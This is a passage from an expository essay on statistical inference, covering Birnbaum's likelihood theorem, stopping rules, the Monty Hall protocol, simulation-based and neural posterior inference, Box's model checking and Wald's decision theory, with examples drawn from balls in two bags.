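Mayo denies that a frequentist who accepts both principles must accept the conclusion. In her view, Cox's example is meant to show which long-run probabilities to use. Once we know which instrument produced the reading, we should use that instrument's probabilities instead of averaging over both. But Birnbaum's sufficiency step treats the two plans as a single experiment, and a frequentist analysing that experiment would average over the two plans.

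For the coin, averaging over the two plans gives a p-value of 0.053 whichever plan was used. Conditioning on the plan actually used, as Cox recommends, gives 0.073 for one plan and 0.033 for the other. Mayo argues that each calculation makes sense by itself, but that Birnbaum needs both to apply to the same result at once.

Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replied that Mayo had confused Cox's principle with Birnbaum's. Cox's principle requires us to replace one analysis with another, while Birnbaum's requires only that we draw the same conclusion in two situations, whatever that conclusion is. Dawid agreed that the likelihood principle does not follow from Cox's principle, but said this was irrelevant to Birnbaum's theorem.

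Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, find a similar mismatch in Mayo's account of sufficiency. They distinguish the output of a statistical method from the conclusion a person finally draws. Mayo applies the sufficiency principle to outputs and the conditionality principle to conclusions, so the two cannot be combined as Birnbaum's proof requires. If both principles apply to conclusions, the proof works, and someone who reports 0.073 for one plan and 0.033 for the other within the mixed experiment violates the sufficiency principle.

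Although some commentators sided against Mayo, one statistician accepted her reasoning in another *Discussion* of the paper (2014) but did not think it completely disposed of the theorem.

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, for models with finitely many results and parameter values. Their conditionality principle is stronger than the one about randomly chosen experiments because it allows conditioning on any ancillary statistic, and it implies the likelihood principle without the sufficiency principle. A chain of four conditioning steps can link any two results with proportional likelihoods, so if each step leaves the evidence unchanged, the two results must provide the same evidence.

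Birnbaum's theorem is correct, and Mayo's argument is a better reason to reject his version of the conditionality principle than to reject his proof. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota also think the open question is whether conditioning should count as an equality of evidence. Some statisticians have suggested that conditioning refines the evidence instead of preserving it. If so, the steps in Birnbaum's proof would not establish an equality.

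Birnbaum himself came to doubt his result. Mayo quotes him as calling it "the monster of the likelihood axiom" in 1975 and blaming it on an unqualified equivalence in his statement of conditionality. He also objected that likelihoods alone do not control the probability of misinterpreting the data.

Frequentists can also restrict when one of the two principles applies, though Dawid thinks such restrictions look ad hoc. Or they can accept that two results are equivalent as evidence but still prefer methods that limit long-run errors, as Gandenberger suggests in *U-PHIL* (Gandenberger and Hennig, 2013). The second response seems stronger because it does not depend on finding a mistake in the theorem.

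### Stopping when the result looks good

A *stopping rule* is a plan for deciding when to stop collecting data. Under the likelihood principle, the rule does not affect our conclusions as long as the decision to stop depends on the unknown quantity only through the data we have seen. To frequentists, this seems to encourage cheating.

Suppose an experimenter takes measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and the true mean is zero. After each measurement, the experimenter checks whether the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, stops as soon as it is, and reports a p-value below 0.05. With unlimited time, the experimenter is certain to get such a p-value eventually.

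In Mayo's example, this happens after 169 measurements. Someone who had planned to take 169 measurements and got the same average would calculate the same likelihood, but would have had only a 5% chance of a false alarm. Mayo argues that reporting the two results identically throws away relevant information. She quotes Cox's view that the example is enough to refute the likelihood principle.

Testing after 100 measurements as well as after 200 raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%. To bring it back to 5%, we can require the average to be at least 2.18 standard errors from zero at either check.

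Berger and Wolpert find the consequences of such corrections strange. In their example, a scientist's first 100 measurements average two standard errors from zero. A statistician asks what the scientist would have done if this had not been significant. The scientist would have taken another 100, so the threshold becomes 2.18 and the result is no longer significant. The scientist then takes another 100, and the combined average is 2.1 standard errors from zero. This isn't significant either, but it would have been if the scientist had not paused to do the first calculation. If the combined average is 2.2 standard errors from zero instead, its significance may depend on whether the scientist would have had enough grant money for a third batch.

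A frequentist can reply that the adjustment accounts for an extra opportunity to raise a false alarm, not for the scientist's private thoughts. This reply is fair when the plan is on record, but it is less helpful when the scientist had no plan, because we then have to guess what would have happened.

The two bags illustrate the Bayesian answer. Suppose a coin toss chose the bag, and an experimenter who wants us to believe the bag is A keeps drawing until the posterior for A is above 0.95. The experimenter stops when the reds outnumber the whites by four. The odds for A are then (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the posterior is 0.967.

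If the bag is A, the experimenter is certain to reach this point eventually. If it is B, the probability of ever reaching it is (3/7)⁴, or 0.034. In 10,000 repetitions, split evenly between the bags, the experimenter would announce bag A correctly about 5,000 times and wrongly about 169 times. The announcement would be right in 5,000 of 5,169 cases, or 96.7% of the time, which matches the posterior, so stopping at a favourable moment hasn't made the posterior misleading.

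This defence requires a suitable prior. With a flat prior for the true mean, the 95% posterior interval is the same as the usual confidence interval, so an experimenter who keeps measuring until the sample mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero can always exclude zero. Berger and Wolpert answer that zero should then have its own prior probability, as a Bayesian would for the thermometer.

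For example, suppose we give zero a prior probability of 1/2 and spread the rest over a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the experimenter stops after 169 measurements, the posterior probability of zero is 0.66. If the experimenter stops after 10,000, the posterior probability is 0.94, because with that many measurements an average within two standard errors of zero is very close to zero. A frequentist may still prefer a 5% limit on false alarms that holds without any prior.

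### What the host would have done

A stopping rule drops out of the posterior when it depends only on data that we see in full. Often, however, how we get the data depends on the unknown we are trying to infer. The best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle.

A car is behind one of three doors, with equal probability, and there are goats behind the other two. We pick door 1. The host opens door 3, shows us a goat and offers to let us switch to door 2. It is tempting to reason that the goat has only ruled out door 3, leaving doors 1 and 2 equally probable. Whether this is right depends on how the host chose a door. The first three rows of this table give the probability that the host would open door 3 and reveal a goat:

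| Where the car is | Host avoids the car and chooses at random between two goats | Host does not know and opens door 2 or 3 at random | Host avoids the car and opens door 3 whenever possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Door 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that switching wins | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the usual version of the Monty Hall problem, the host knows where the car is and never reveals it. Suppose the player picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, the host could have opened door 2 instead, and we assume he was equally likely to do so. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so switching wins with probability 2/3.

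If the car is behind door 2, a host who doesn't know where it is might have opened that door and revealed it. That possibility halves the probability of what we saw if the car is there, so the two remaining doors are equally probable.

The two closed doors are also equally probable when the host in the last column opens door 3. But when this host opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3. Over many games with any host who avoids the car, always switching wins two-thirds of the time, because it wins whenever our first pick was wrong.

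### Protocols

Shafer argued in 1985 that we should not update on new information until we have specified a *protocol*, meaning the rules that determine what we could learn and under what circumstances. In Monty Hall, we learn that a host following certain rules opened door 3 and showed us a goat, which is more than learning that there is a goat behind door 3. Shafer (2022), commenting on work by the statisticians Gong and Meng, quotes their diagnosis that the story in such a puzzle implies a complete set of joint probabilities but specifies only some of them.

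In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) call the set of possible facts alone, such as the three locations of the car, the "naive space." The "sophisticated space" combines each fact with what we might be told. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, but we may not know all the probabilities we need. They stress that the problem is the same whether we treat the probabilities as frequencies or degrees of belief.

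Naive conditioning simply removes the possibilities that a message rules out and rescales the rest. It is safe when the message is equally probable under every possibility that it leaves open. If U is the set of remaining possibilities, we need:

P(told U | w) = P(told U | w′) for every w and w′ in U

Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, and first developed it for problems with missing data. When it holds, the message has the same probability under every outcome still possible, so that probability cancels in Bayes' theorem. The ignorant host satisfies the condition, because the probability that he opens a particular door and reveals a goat is 1/2 whichever of the other two doors hides the car. The usual host does not, because his probability of opening that door is 1/2 if the car is behind the contestant's door and 1 if it is behind the remaining door.

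The condition always holds when the possible messages are accurate and do not overlap, as when someone tells us whether a die roll was odd or even. When messages overlap, the condition may be impossible to satisfy. *Updating Probabilities* says it holds rather infrequently, and *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives a simple case.

Someone rolls a die and truthfully tells us either "four or less" or "three or more". After a 1 they have to say "four or less", and after a 6 they have to say "three or more". For naive conditioning to give the right probabilities with both messages, they would have to give both messages every time they rolled a 3, which is impossible because they give only one message per roll. If they choose between the messages at random after a 3 or a 4, hearing "four or less" gives a probability of 2/3 that the roll was a 1 or a 2, while naive conditioning gives 1/2.

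### Data that we never see

Research results can reach us through a similar filter. A *selection effect* occurs when the chance that we see a result depends on what the result is. Suppose a friend keeps drawing batches of five balls from the unknown bag and shows us only the first batch with exactly four reds. Either bag will eventually produce such a batch, so the probability that we see four reds is 1 whichever bag it is. The likelihood ratio falls from 12.7 to 1, and we learn nothing about which bag our friend is using.

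If the friend also says how many batches it took, we do learn something about which bag it was, since the average is about three batches for bag A and 35 for bag B.

The friend and the experimenter who stopped with four more reds than whites both waited for a result they liked. But the experimenter showed us every ball, including the ones that favoured bag B, whereas the friend hid the unsuccessful batches. A Bayesian can therefore ignore the experimenter's stopping rule but has to include the friend's selection in the model.

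Frequentists and Bayesians can agree that to calculate the probability of what we saw, we have to know what the host would have done if the car had been elsewhere, or what the friend would have done with a batch of three reds. But once a Bayesian has the probability of the actual observation under each hypothesis, the probabilities of other observations don't affect the posterior. A frequentist still needs them to calculate how often a method would give the wrong answer.

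This disagreement is about conclusions within a model that both sides accept. Mayo points out that the likelihood principle assumes the model, so even someone who follows the principle can use other features of the data to check whether the model is adequate.

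## What is the forward model used for once the data are in?

Once we have drawn four reds from the unknown bag, Bayes' theorem uses only one row of the table of forward probabilities, but statisticians still use the rest of the model. They run it on a computer to find posteriors that are too hard to calculate directly, and they compare its predictions with the data to see whether any of the models they are considering is adequate.

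### Finding the posterior by simulation

A computer can carry out the 10,000 repetitions tabulated earlier for the shelf of ten bags. Each time, it picks a bag at random, simulates five draws from it, and records the type of bag and the number of reds. We then keep only the cases with four reds, as in our data. About 360 of the remaining 615 cases will come from bag A and 255 from bag B, so bag A's share is 0.585, the same as its posterior.

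This method is *rejection sampling*. The prior determines how often the computer picks each type of bag, and the likelihood determines how often each type produces a match, so we don't need a formula for either. The answer is approximate, because chance affects how many cases match. With about 615 matches, the simulated share will usually be within 0.04 of the exact posterior, and more repetitions would bring it closer.

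We can also use the matching cases to predict the next ball. If we draw a sixth ball in each case, about 53% of those balls will be red, which agrees with the posterior predictive probability.

We don't need simulation for the bags because we can do the sums by hand. With many unknown parameters, the hard part is usually calculating the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which adds up the prior times the likelihood over every combination of values. If we can calculate the likelihood for any given combination, the usual method is *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues published the first version in 1953 for a problem in physics. Martin and colleagues describe how it became the main method of Bayesian computation in the 1990s.

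In the simplest form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the computer starts at one parameter value and proposes a random move to another. If the prior times the likelihood is higher at the new value, the computer moves there. If the product is lower, the computer moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one, and otherwise stays put. The denominator in Bayes' theorem is the same for both values, so it cancels. In the long run, the share of steps spent at each value matches the posterior.

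The products are 0.0360 for bag A and 0.0255 for bag B. The computer always moves from B to A, and it moves from A to B about 71% of the time, so it spends 58.5% of its steps at A.

### Simulators without a likelihood

Many scientific models are computer programs that can produce simulated data but give no way to calculate a likelihood. The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of someone throwing a ball at an unknown angle. The program adds a random tailwind and a random measurement error, then reports how far the ball went. To find the probability of a given distance at a given angle, we would have to add up the probabilities for every possible strength of wind. That is manageable for a single tailwind, but a realistic simulator may have thousands of hidden random quantities.

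Rejection sampling still works in principle, because it only requires running the program. But if the ball went 13 metres, no simulated throw will land at exactly that distance. *Approximate Bayesian computation* therefore keeps every throw that lands close enough. Population geneticists were the first to apply it to models with intractable likelihoods, in the late 1990s.

The margin that counts as close enough is the *tolerance*. A wide tolerance keeps more cases but makes the answer less accurate, as we can see by relaxing the match for the bags:

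| Results we accept as matching four reds | Cases kept out of 10,000 | Share from bag A |
|---|---|---|
| Four reds only | 615 | 0.585 |
| Within one of four | 2,305 | 0.363 |
| Within two of four | 5,215 | 0.186 |
| Any result | 10,000 | 0.100 |

As the tolerance grows, the answer moves back towards the prior of 0.1, because we use less of the information in the data.

Another difficulty is deciding which features of the simulated data should match the real data. Suppose that 14 of 20 draws are red. Bag A would reproduce the exact order of colours only about five times in a million, but it would give 14 reds 19% of the time. Matching the count therefore takes far fewer simulations, and it is just as accurate because the count is a sufficient statistic. For most complex models nobody knows a sufficient statistic, so researchers choose *summary statistics* that they hope will keep most of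 the information. A poor choice can lose much of it. Summarising the five draws only by whether most of them were red would have given bag A a posterior probability of 0.363 instead of 0.585.

### Training a network on simulated cases

A newer approach, *neural posterior estimation*, uses a neural network to avoid both the tolerance and the hand-picked summaries. Researchers draw parameter values from the prior, run the simulator with each one, and train the network on the resulting pairs of parameter and data. The network takes the data as input and returns a probability distribution for the parameter.

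During training, the network's penalty for each simulated case is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true parameter. The 615 cases with four reds show why this leads to the posterior. The input is the same in all of them, so the network must give bag A the same probability q each time. The total penalty is −360 log q − 255 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 360/615, or 0.585.

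The network learns this for every possible result at once, and it can interpolate between simulated results, so the real data need not match any of them exactly. After training, it can return a posterior for new data almost immediately. Statisticians call this *amortised* inference, because they run the simulations once and reuse the trained network for each new dataset. Deistler and colleagues report that most successful applications have needed at least a few thousand simulations. In other versions, the network learns the likelihood or a likelihood ratio, which MCMC then uses to sample from the posterior.

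Because the training data are pairs, a network can also learn to work in both directions. *A reversible simulator* (van Leeuwen, 2025) describes a model that learns the joint distribution of cause and effect. For a CT scanner, such a model can simulate the measurements from the image or infer the image from the measurements.

Two recent comparisons from epidemiology suggest that the networks can be accurate as well as fast. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (2026) finds that a network's posteriors agree closely with those from rejection sampling with exact matches, the method we used for the bags. In *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models* (2026), a trained network produced 3,000 draws from the posterior in 0.06 to 0.34 seconds per epidemic, while MCMC took 11 to 108 minutes.

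Astronomers need to know quickly where neutron stars have merged so that they can point their telescopes there and catch the light early. In 2017, they found the light from a merger 11 hours after detectors picked up its gravitational waves. *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on simulated signals with added detector noise. The network estimates all 17 parameters of a merger, including its position and distance, in about a second. The best earlier method of similar accuracy took six minutes to find the position and two hours to estimate all the parameters.

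The network reproduced the published results for the 2017 merger and another from 2019. The area of sky to search was typically about 30% smaller than with the fast approximate method astronomers use for initial alerts.

Dax and colleagues also correct the network's errors by *importance sampling*. They weight each parameter value that the network draws by the prior times the likelihood, divided by the probability that the network gave that value. If a badly trained network gave each bag a probability of 1/2, for example, the weights for A and B would be in the ratio 0.0360 to 0.0255, and the weighted share for A would again be 0.585.

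This correction works only for simulators whose likelihood we can calculate. It also does not fix errors in the model. Dax and colleagues assume that the detector noise is steady and follows a normal distribution, but a loud burst of interference overlapped the 2017 signal. They think this could explain why the true position was near the edge of the network's estimate from the data before the merger.

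### Checking the computation

Without a likelihood to correct the network, we need another way to check its posteriors. *Simulation-based calibration* does this with simulated cases, where we know the true parameter even though we don't know the true posterior. We draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data from it, use the network to compute a posterior from the data, and see where the true parameter falls within that posterior. We repeat this many times.

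For the bags, when the method gives bag A a probability of 0.585, the data should have come from bag A about 58.5% of the time. For a continuous parameter, such as the angle of a throw, we can draw 99 values from each posterior and rank the true value among them. If the posteriors are correct, the true value and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The same reasoning showed that the first ball on Bayes's table was equally likely to have any place from left to right. If the true value ranks near the top or bottom too often, the posteriors are too narrow.

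*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) cites evidence from 2022 that common methods can produce overconfident posteriors unless researchers take special care. An amortised network makes the check practical because it can produce the many posteriors required with little computation.

However, a bad method can still pass the check. One that ignored the data and always gave bag A a probability of 0.1 would pass, because a tenth of the simulated cases come from bag A. A method can also pass if its errors for some kinds of data cancel its errors for others. Since all the test data come from the simulator, the check can't show whether the simulator resembles the real world.

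### When every model is wrong

Suppose 100 draws from the unknown bag give 50 reds. The likelihood for both bags is 0.7⁵⁰ × 0.3⁵⁰ times the number of possible orders. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior equals the prior. If the bag came from the shelf of ten, the probability that it is bag A stays at 0.1 after the draws.

But it is hard to believe that the bag is either A or B. In 100 draws, bag A gives 70 reds on average with a standard deviation of 4.6, so 50 reds is 4.4 standard deviations below its average. The same result is equally far above bag B's average of 30. Bag A would give 50 reds or fewer only about once in 45,000 sets of 100 draws.

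The posterior doesn't show this, because it divides a total probability of 1 among only the bags we considered. If we had given a half-red bag a prior of even 1/1,000, its posterior would be 0.86, because 50 reds are about 6,100 times as probable from that bag as from either A or B.

The posterior can look decisive even when none of the models fits the data. Suppose bag B held 40% red balls instead of 30%, and 1,000 draws gave 500 reds. The likelihood ratio would be about 10²⁹ to 1 in favour of B, yet 500 would be 6.5 standard deviations above the 400 expected from B.

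### Box's division of labour

The statistician George Box argued that science needs two kinds of inference, *criticism* and *estimation*, which call for different methods. He set out this view in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) and added replies to objections in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982).

Box counts the prior as part of the model, so that the model gives a joint probability to every combination of parameter θ and data y. We can split this joint probability into two factors:

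P(θ, y) = P(y) × P(θ | y)

The first factor is the prior predictive distribution, which we can work out before seeing any data. Box uses it for criticism, by checking whether the data we got are surprisingly improbable under the model. The second factor is the posterior, which he uses for estimation if the model passes this check. In Box's scheme, estimation is Bayesian but criticism is frequentist, because it compares the actual data with data that the model might have produced but didn't.

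This comparison is a *prior predictive check*. Box's version adds up the predictive probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the one observed. For 50 reds, with a prior of 1/10 for bag A, the total is about 0.00006. The check here should use the result's probability rather than its distance from the average, because with a prior of 1/2 the predictive average would be exactly 50 reds, even though the model makes that result extremely unlikely.

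Box's example is an unknown chance of success that we expect to be about 0.2. The prior carries about as much information as 20 earlier trials, and we plan ten more. If three of the ten succeed, the check gives 0.42 and we have no reason to doubt the model. If eight succeed, it gives 0.0013. The posterior mean is then 0.4, between the 0.2 we expected and the 0.8 we observed, and the posterior gives very little probability to values near either. Box would want us to question the prior before using such an estimate. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) warn that after a failed check the posterior describes the parameters of a model "of questionable relevance".

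Now suppose we are nearly certain that the chance is 0.2, as we might be for a well-made five-sided spinning top. Almost no data could move the posterior away from 0.2. The predictive check then becomes an ordinary significance test of the hypothesis that the chance is 0.2, and after eight successes it gives a p-value of about 0.00008. Box thought this was the most satisfactory justification for significance tests.

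Box argued that a Bayesian can't avoid the need for a separate kind of inference by listing more models and comparing their posteriors, because that assumes we have already thought of every possibility. He imagined three models with posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third looks nearly certain, but a fourth model that nobody has considered might be a thousand times as probable as the other three together. Including it would reduce the third model's probability to about 0.001. Studying how the data depart from the third model's predictions could show that something was wrong and suggest what the fourth model might be.

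I think Box is right about this. We can reserve some prior probability for "none of the above", but that phrase doesn't specify how probable 50 reds would be, so we can't use Bayes' theorem to update it.

Like Mayo, Box applies the likelihood principle only while we assume the model is true, so he uses it for estimation but not for criticising the model. Suppose 100 draws give 70 reds followed by 30 whites. As long as we trust the model, the order is irrelevant, and the count of 70 overwhelmingly favours bag A. But if someone had returned each ball and shaken the bag, the colour would have changed about 42 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, whereas here it changed once. Perhaps someone forgot to shake the bag, or swapped it for another.

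To find this problem, we had to choose a feature of the data to examine, here the number of colour changes. All orders of 70 reds and 30 whites are equally improbable, so checking the exact sequence would not have singled this one out. Bailey and Box recommend several checks, each sensitive to a particular fault. They first examine the assumptions about how the data arise, and then whether the prior agrees with the data.

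### Checking a fitted model

A prior predictive check is less useful when the prior is very vague, because the model then spreads its predictions so widely that almost no result seems surprising. If the prior is flat over an infinite range, there may be no proper predictive distribution.

A *posterior predictive check* avoids this by using the posterior in place of the prior. We repeatedly draw a parameter value from the posterior and simulate a new data set of the same size, then see whether the real data look out of place among the simulated ones. For the 50 reds, the posterior equals the prior, so the two checks are the same. Nearly all the simulated data sets have close to 30 or close to 70 reds.

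Donald Rubin was an early advocate of such checks. He thought that applied Bayesians should also calculate frequencies, such as how often a model would produce data like theirs. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, describes a common belief that Bayesians should instead put all their effort into choosing one model in advance, after which every conclusion follows automatically from Bayes' theorem. In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, he prefers to devise procedures with Bayesian methods but still wants to evaluate them with frequentist ones, because all idealisations, including Bayesian ones, are oversimplifications. Little built on the work of Box and Rubin in *Calibrated Bayes*, a 2005 address to the American Statistical Association, to propose a compromise that the whole profession could adopt.

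The main objection to posterior predictive checks is that they use the data twice, once to fit the model and again to test it. Fitting pulls the model towards the data, which makes the test easier to pass. In Box's example of eight successes in ten trials, the prior predictive probability of eight or more successes is 0.0013. The posterior predictive probability of eight or more in ten new trials is 0.026, about 20 times as high. With a uniform prior, it would have been 0.55, and no number of successes could have looked surprising.

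When the model is correct, the p-value from a posterior predictive check often has less than a 5% chance of falling below 0.05, so it isn't an ordinary p-value. Defenders reply that the check shows whether the fitted model can reproduce the features of the data that we care about, which is worth knowing even without a fixed error rate. Using the data twice usually favours the model, so a clear failure is still strong evidence against it.

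It also helps to check a feature that the fitting does not control. We can match any count by adjusting the proportion of reds, but no proportion makes it likely that draws including 70 reds and 30 whites will change colour only once. Another solution is to fit the model to part of the data and test it on the rest, though this leaves less data for both fitting and testing. We can also run the whole procedure, including the fitting, on data simulated from the model and see how often it gives a result as extreme as ours. This restores a known error rate but takes much more computation.

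These replies seem to me to justify using the check to look for faults, but they do not justify treating a pass as evidence that the posterior is correct. Deistler and colleagues point out that a posterior concentrated entirely on the best-fitting parameter value could pass perfectly, although it would express no uncertainty. We need simulation-based calibration to detect that mistake.

### Simulators that do not match reality

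KIPAC's *Generative Models* explains that no model captures every detail of how data arise, and that a model that did would be too cumbersome to use. A model is *misspecified* when its assumptions don't match the process that produced the data. The effects of misspecification depend partly on how we calculate the posterior.

With MCMC and plenty of data, the posterior settles on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the truth, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls this result wrong but interpretable. In the example with 500 reds, the posterior settled on the bag with 40% red balls, which was at least the closer of the two.

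A neural network may not even do that. Suppose a strong gust carries the ball farther than any simulated throw, or someone throws it backwards when the prior allows only forward throws. Deistler and colleagues explain that neural methods can then behave erratically and return a posterior that has little to do with either the simulator or the true angle. The network won't necessarily return the posterior for the nearest distance it met in training, or a very uncertain one. It has learned only from simulated data, and its training doesn't determine what it should return for data unlike any of them.

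The simplest precaution is to compare the real data with the simulated data before training the network, which is another prior predictive check. With complicated data, a problem may show up only in a combination of features that each look normal, so researchers can train a second network to estimate how probable the real data are under the simulator as a whole. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) proposes training several networks on the same task and comparing their posteriors. If the posteriors for the real data disagree, either the training went badly or the simulator is a poor match for the data. Agreement is less informative, because networks trained on the same faulty simulator may make the same mistake.

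When a check fails, the best remedy is to improve the simulator or the prior. If that is impossible, researchers can choose summary statistics that leave out features the simulator is known to get wrong. This loses some information about the parameters, but the simulator may be able to reproduce the remaining features.

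## When should a decision rest on forward averages, and when on the posterior?

Even when we trust the model, we can't decide what to do from the posterior alone, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the bag came from the shelf of ten, so the prior for bag A is 1/10, and we have to say whether it is A or B after the five draws. Saying B when the bag is A gives a loss of 5, saying A when it is B gives a loss of 1, and a correct answer gives no loss.

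We can wait for the draws and then use the posterior to choose the answer with the lower expected loss. Or we can work out in advance how different *decision rules* would perform on average, and choose one. A decision rule is a plan that gives an answer for every possible number of reds. For anyone who accepts the prior, both approaches lead to the same answers. The choice matters when people have no agreed prior, or when they have to decide something before the data arrive.

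### Loss and risk

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a general theory of such choices between 1939 and 1950. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls it frequentist because Wald judged decision rules as procedures chosen before seeing the data.

A *loss* is the cost of an action when a given model is true, such as 5 for saying "B" when the bag is A. The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss for a fixed model. To find it, we look up the action the rule names for each possible set of data, and average the losses using the forward probabilities:

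R(θ, δ) = Σₓ P(x | θ) × L(θ, δ(x))

Here θ is the model, x is the data, δ(x) is the action that rule δ assigns to x, L is the loss, and Σₓ is the sum over all possible data.

One rule is to say "A" when three or more balls are red. If the bag is A, this rule is wrong when two or fewer balls are red, which has probability 0.163. The loss for that mistake is 5, so the risk is 5 × 0.163 = 0.815. If the bag is B, the rule is wrong when three or more balls are red, which also has probability 0.163. The loss for that mistake is only 1, so the risk is 0.163.

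A rule therefore has a separate risk for each bag. Its *Bayes risk* is the average of these risks, weighted by the prior. For this rule, the Bayes risk is 0.1 × 0.815 + 0.9 × 0.163, or 0.228.

*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) describes Wald's use of averages as a striking exception to the generality of his framework. Relying on averages is open to question because two rules can have the same average loss even though one occasionally leads to disaster. This problem does not arise here because each bag has only two possible losses.

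### Choosing after the draws or before them

Suppose the posterior for bag A after the draws is p. Saying "A" has an expected loss of 1 − p, and saying "B" has an expected loss of 5p. So we should say "A" whenever p is above 1/6.

| Reds in five draws | Posterior for bag A | Expected loss of saying "A" | Expected loss of saying "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.043 |
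| 2 | 0.045 | 0.955 | 0.227 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.794 | 1.029 |
| 4 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 2.927 |
| 5 | 0.885 | 0.115 | 4.424 |

We should say "A" whenever we see three or more reds. After exactly three, the bag is still B with probability 0.794, but wrongly saying "B" is so much worse than wrongly saying "A" that "A" is the better answer. Someone who treated the more probable bag as certain would say "B" here and do worse on average. Manski uses the term *as-if optimization* for the general habit of estimating an unknown quantity and then making the decision that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. The habit is widespread in economics.

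To choose in advance, we compare the average losses of whole rules:

| Say "A" from | Risk if the bag is A | Risk if the bag is B | Bayes risk with a prior of 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 reds (always) | 0 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 1 red | 0.012 | 0.832 | 0.750 |
| 2 reds | 0.154 | 0.472 | 0.440 |
| 3 reds | 0.815 | 0.163 | 0.228 |
| 4 reds | 2.359 | 0.031 | 0.264 |
| 5 reds | 4.160 | 0.002 | 0.418 |
| Never | 5 | 0 | 0.500 |

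The best cut-off is again three reds. But there are 64 ways to assign "A" or "B" to the six possible counts, and the table covers only seven of them. To show that no other rule does better, and that the agreement is no accident, we can write out the Bayes risk in full:

Σ_θ P(θ) Σₓ P(x | θ) × L(θ, δ(x))

This adds up over the data first, for each model, and then over the models. Since it is only a sum, we can change the order and add up over the models first. By Bayes' theorem, P(θ) × P(x | θ) is the same as P(x) × P(θ | x), so the Bayes risk is also:

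Σₓ P(x) Σ_θ P(θ | x) × L(θ, δ(x))

The inner sum is now the posterior expected loss of the action that the rule assigns to data x. We can choose that action separately for each x, so we minimize the total by minimizing each inner sum. When we wait for the data and use the posterior, we do this same minimization for the x we observe.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the two approaches in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). A *normal form* analysis specifies every action in advance, while an *extensive form* analysis deals with each decision when it comes up. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, credit them with showing that the two are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected utility, though this can fail for people who choose in other ways.

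In practice the extensive form often takes less work, because after drawing four reds we need only the posterior for four reds. Choosing a whole rule also means deciding what to do for results that may never occur.

### Choosing a rule without a prior

Someone who refuses to name a prior cannot calculate the last column of the table and has to choose a rule from the two columns of risks. The *minimax* criterion picks the rule whose worst risk is smallest. Among the cut-offs, this is the two-red rule, with a worst risk of 0.472. If the bag came from the shelf of ten, using this rule would nearly double the average loss, from 0.228 to 0.440.

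We can lower the worst risk by randomising. If we say "A" after three or more reds, and 67% of the time after exactly two, the risk is 0.371 whichever bag we have. A Bayesian never needs to randomise in this way, because a mixture of two actions can't have a lower expected loss than the better of them.

The minimax criterion can also lead to absurd choices. Suppose our loss is 5 higher whenever the bag is A, whatever we call it. Bag A is then always the worst case, and the minimax rule is to say "A" without looking at the draws. A common remedy is to minimise the worst *regret*, which is the loss beyond what we would have incurred had we known the truth. The extra 5 is unavoidable, so it doesn't affect the regret, and we go back to a cut-off of two reds. In the original problem a correct answer has zero loss, so loss and regret are the same.

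A significance test of bag B at the 5% level gives another answer. It requires four reds to reject B, because a cut-off of three has a false-alarm probability of 0.163. The test's average loss is 0.264, not much worse than the best rule's, but that is partly luck. If the loss from missing bag A were 500 instead of 5, the test would still require four reds, although the best rule would then be to say "A" after even a single red.

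Manski argues that tests of this kind do not give satisfactory guidance for decisions. Wald's rules can also be used without concluding which model is true. The minimax rule is to choose A after two reds, even though the posterior probability of A from the shelf of ten is only 0.045. This doesn't contradict the posterior, because the rule specifies an action and not the probability that the bag is A.

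### Wald's complete class theorem

We can reject some decision rules without a prior. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher for any model and lower for at least one. For example, a rule that looks only at the first ball and chooses "A" if it is red has a risk of 1.5 for bag A and 0.3 for bag B. A cut-off of three reds has lower risk for both bags, so it dominates this rule. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it.

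Wald proved in one of his *complete class theorems* that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a *Bayes rule*, one that minimises the Bayes risk for some prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) notes that a simple geometric argument supports this result, and we can follow that argument with the bags.

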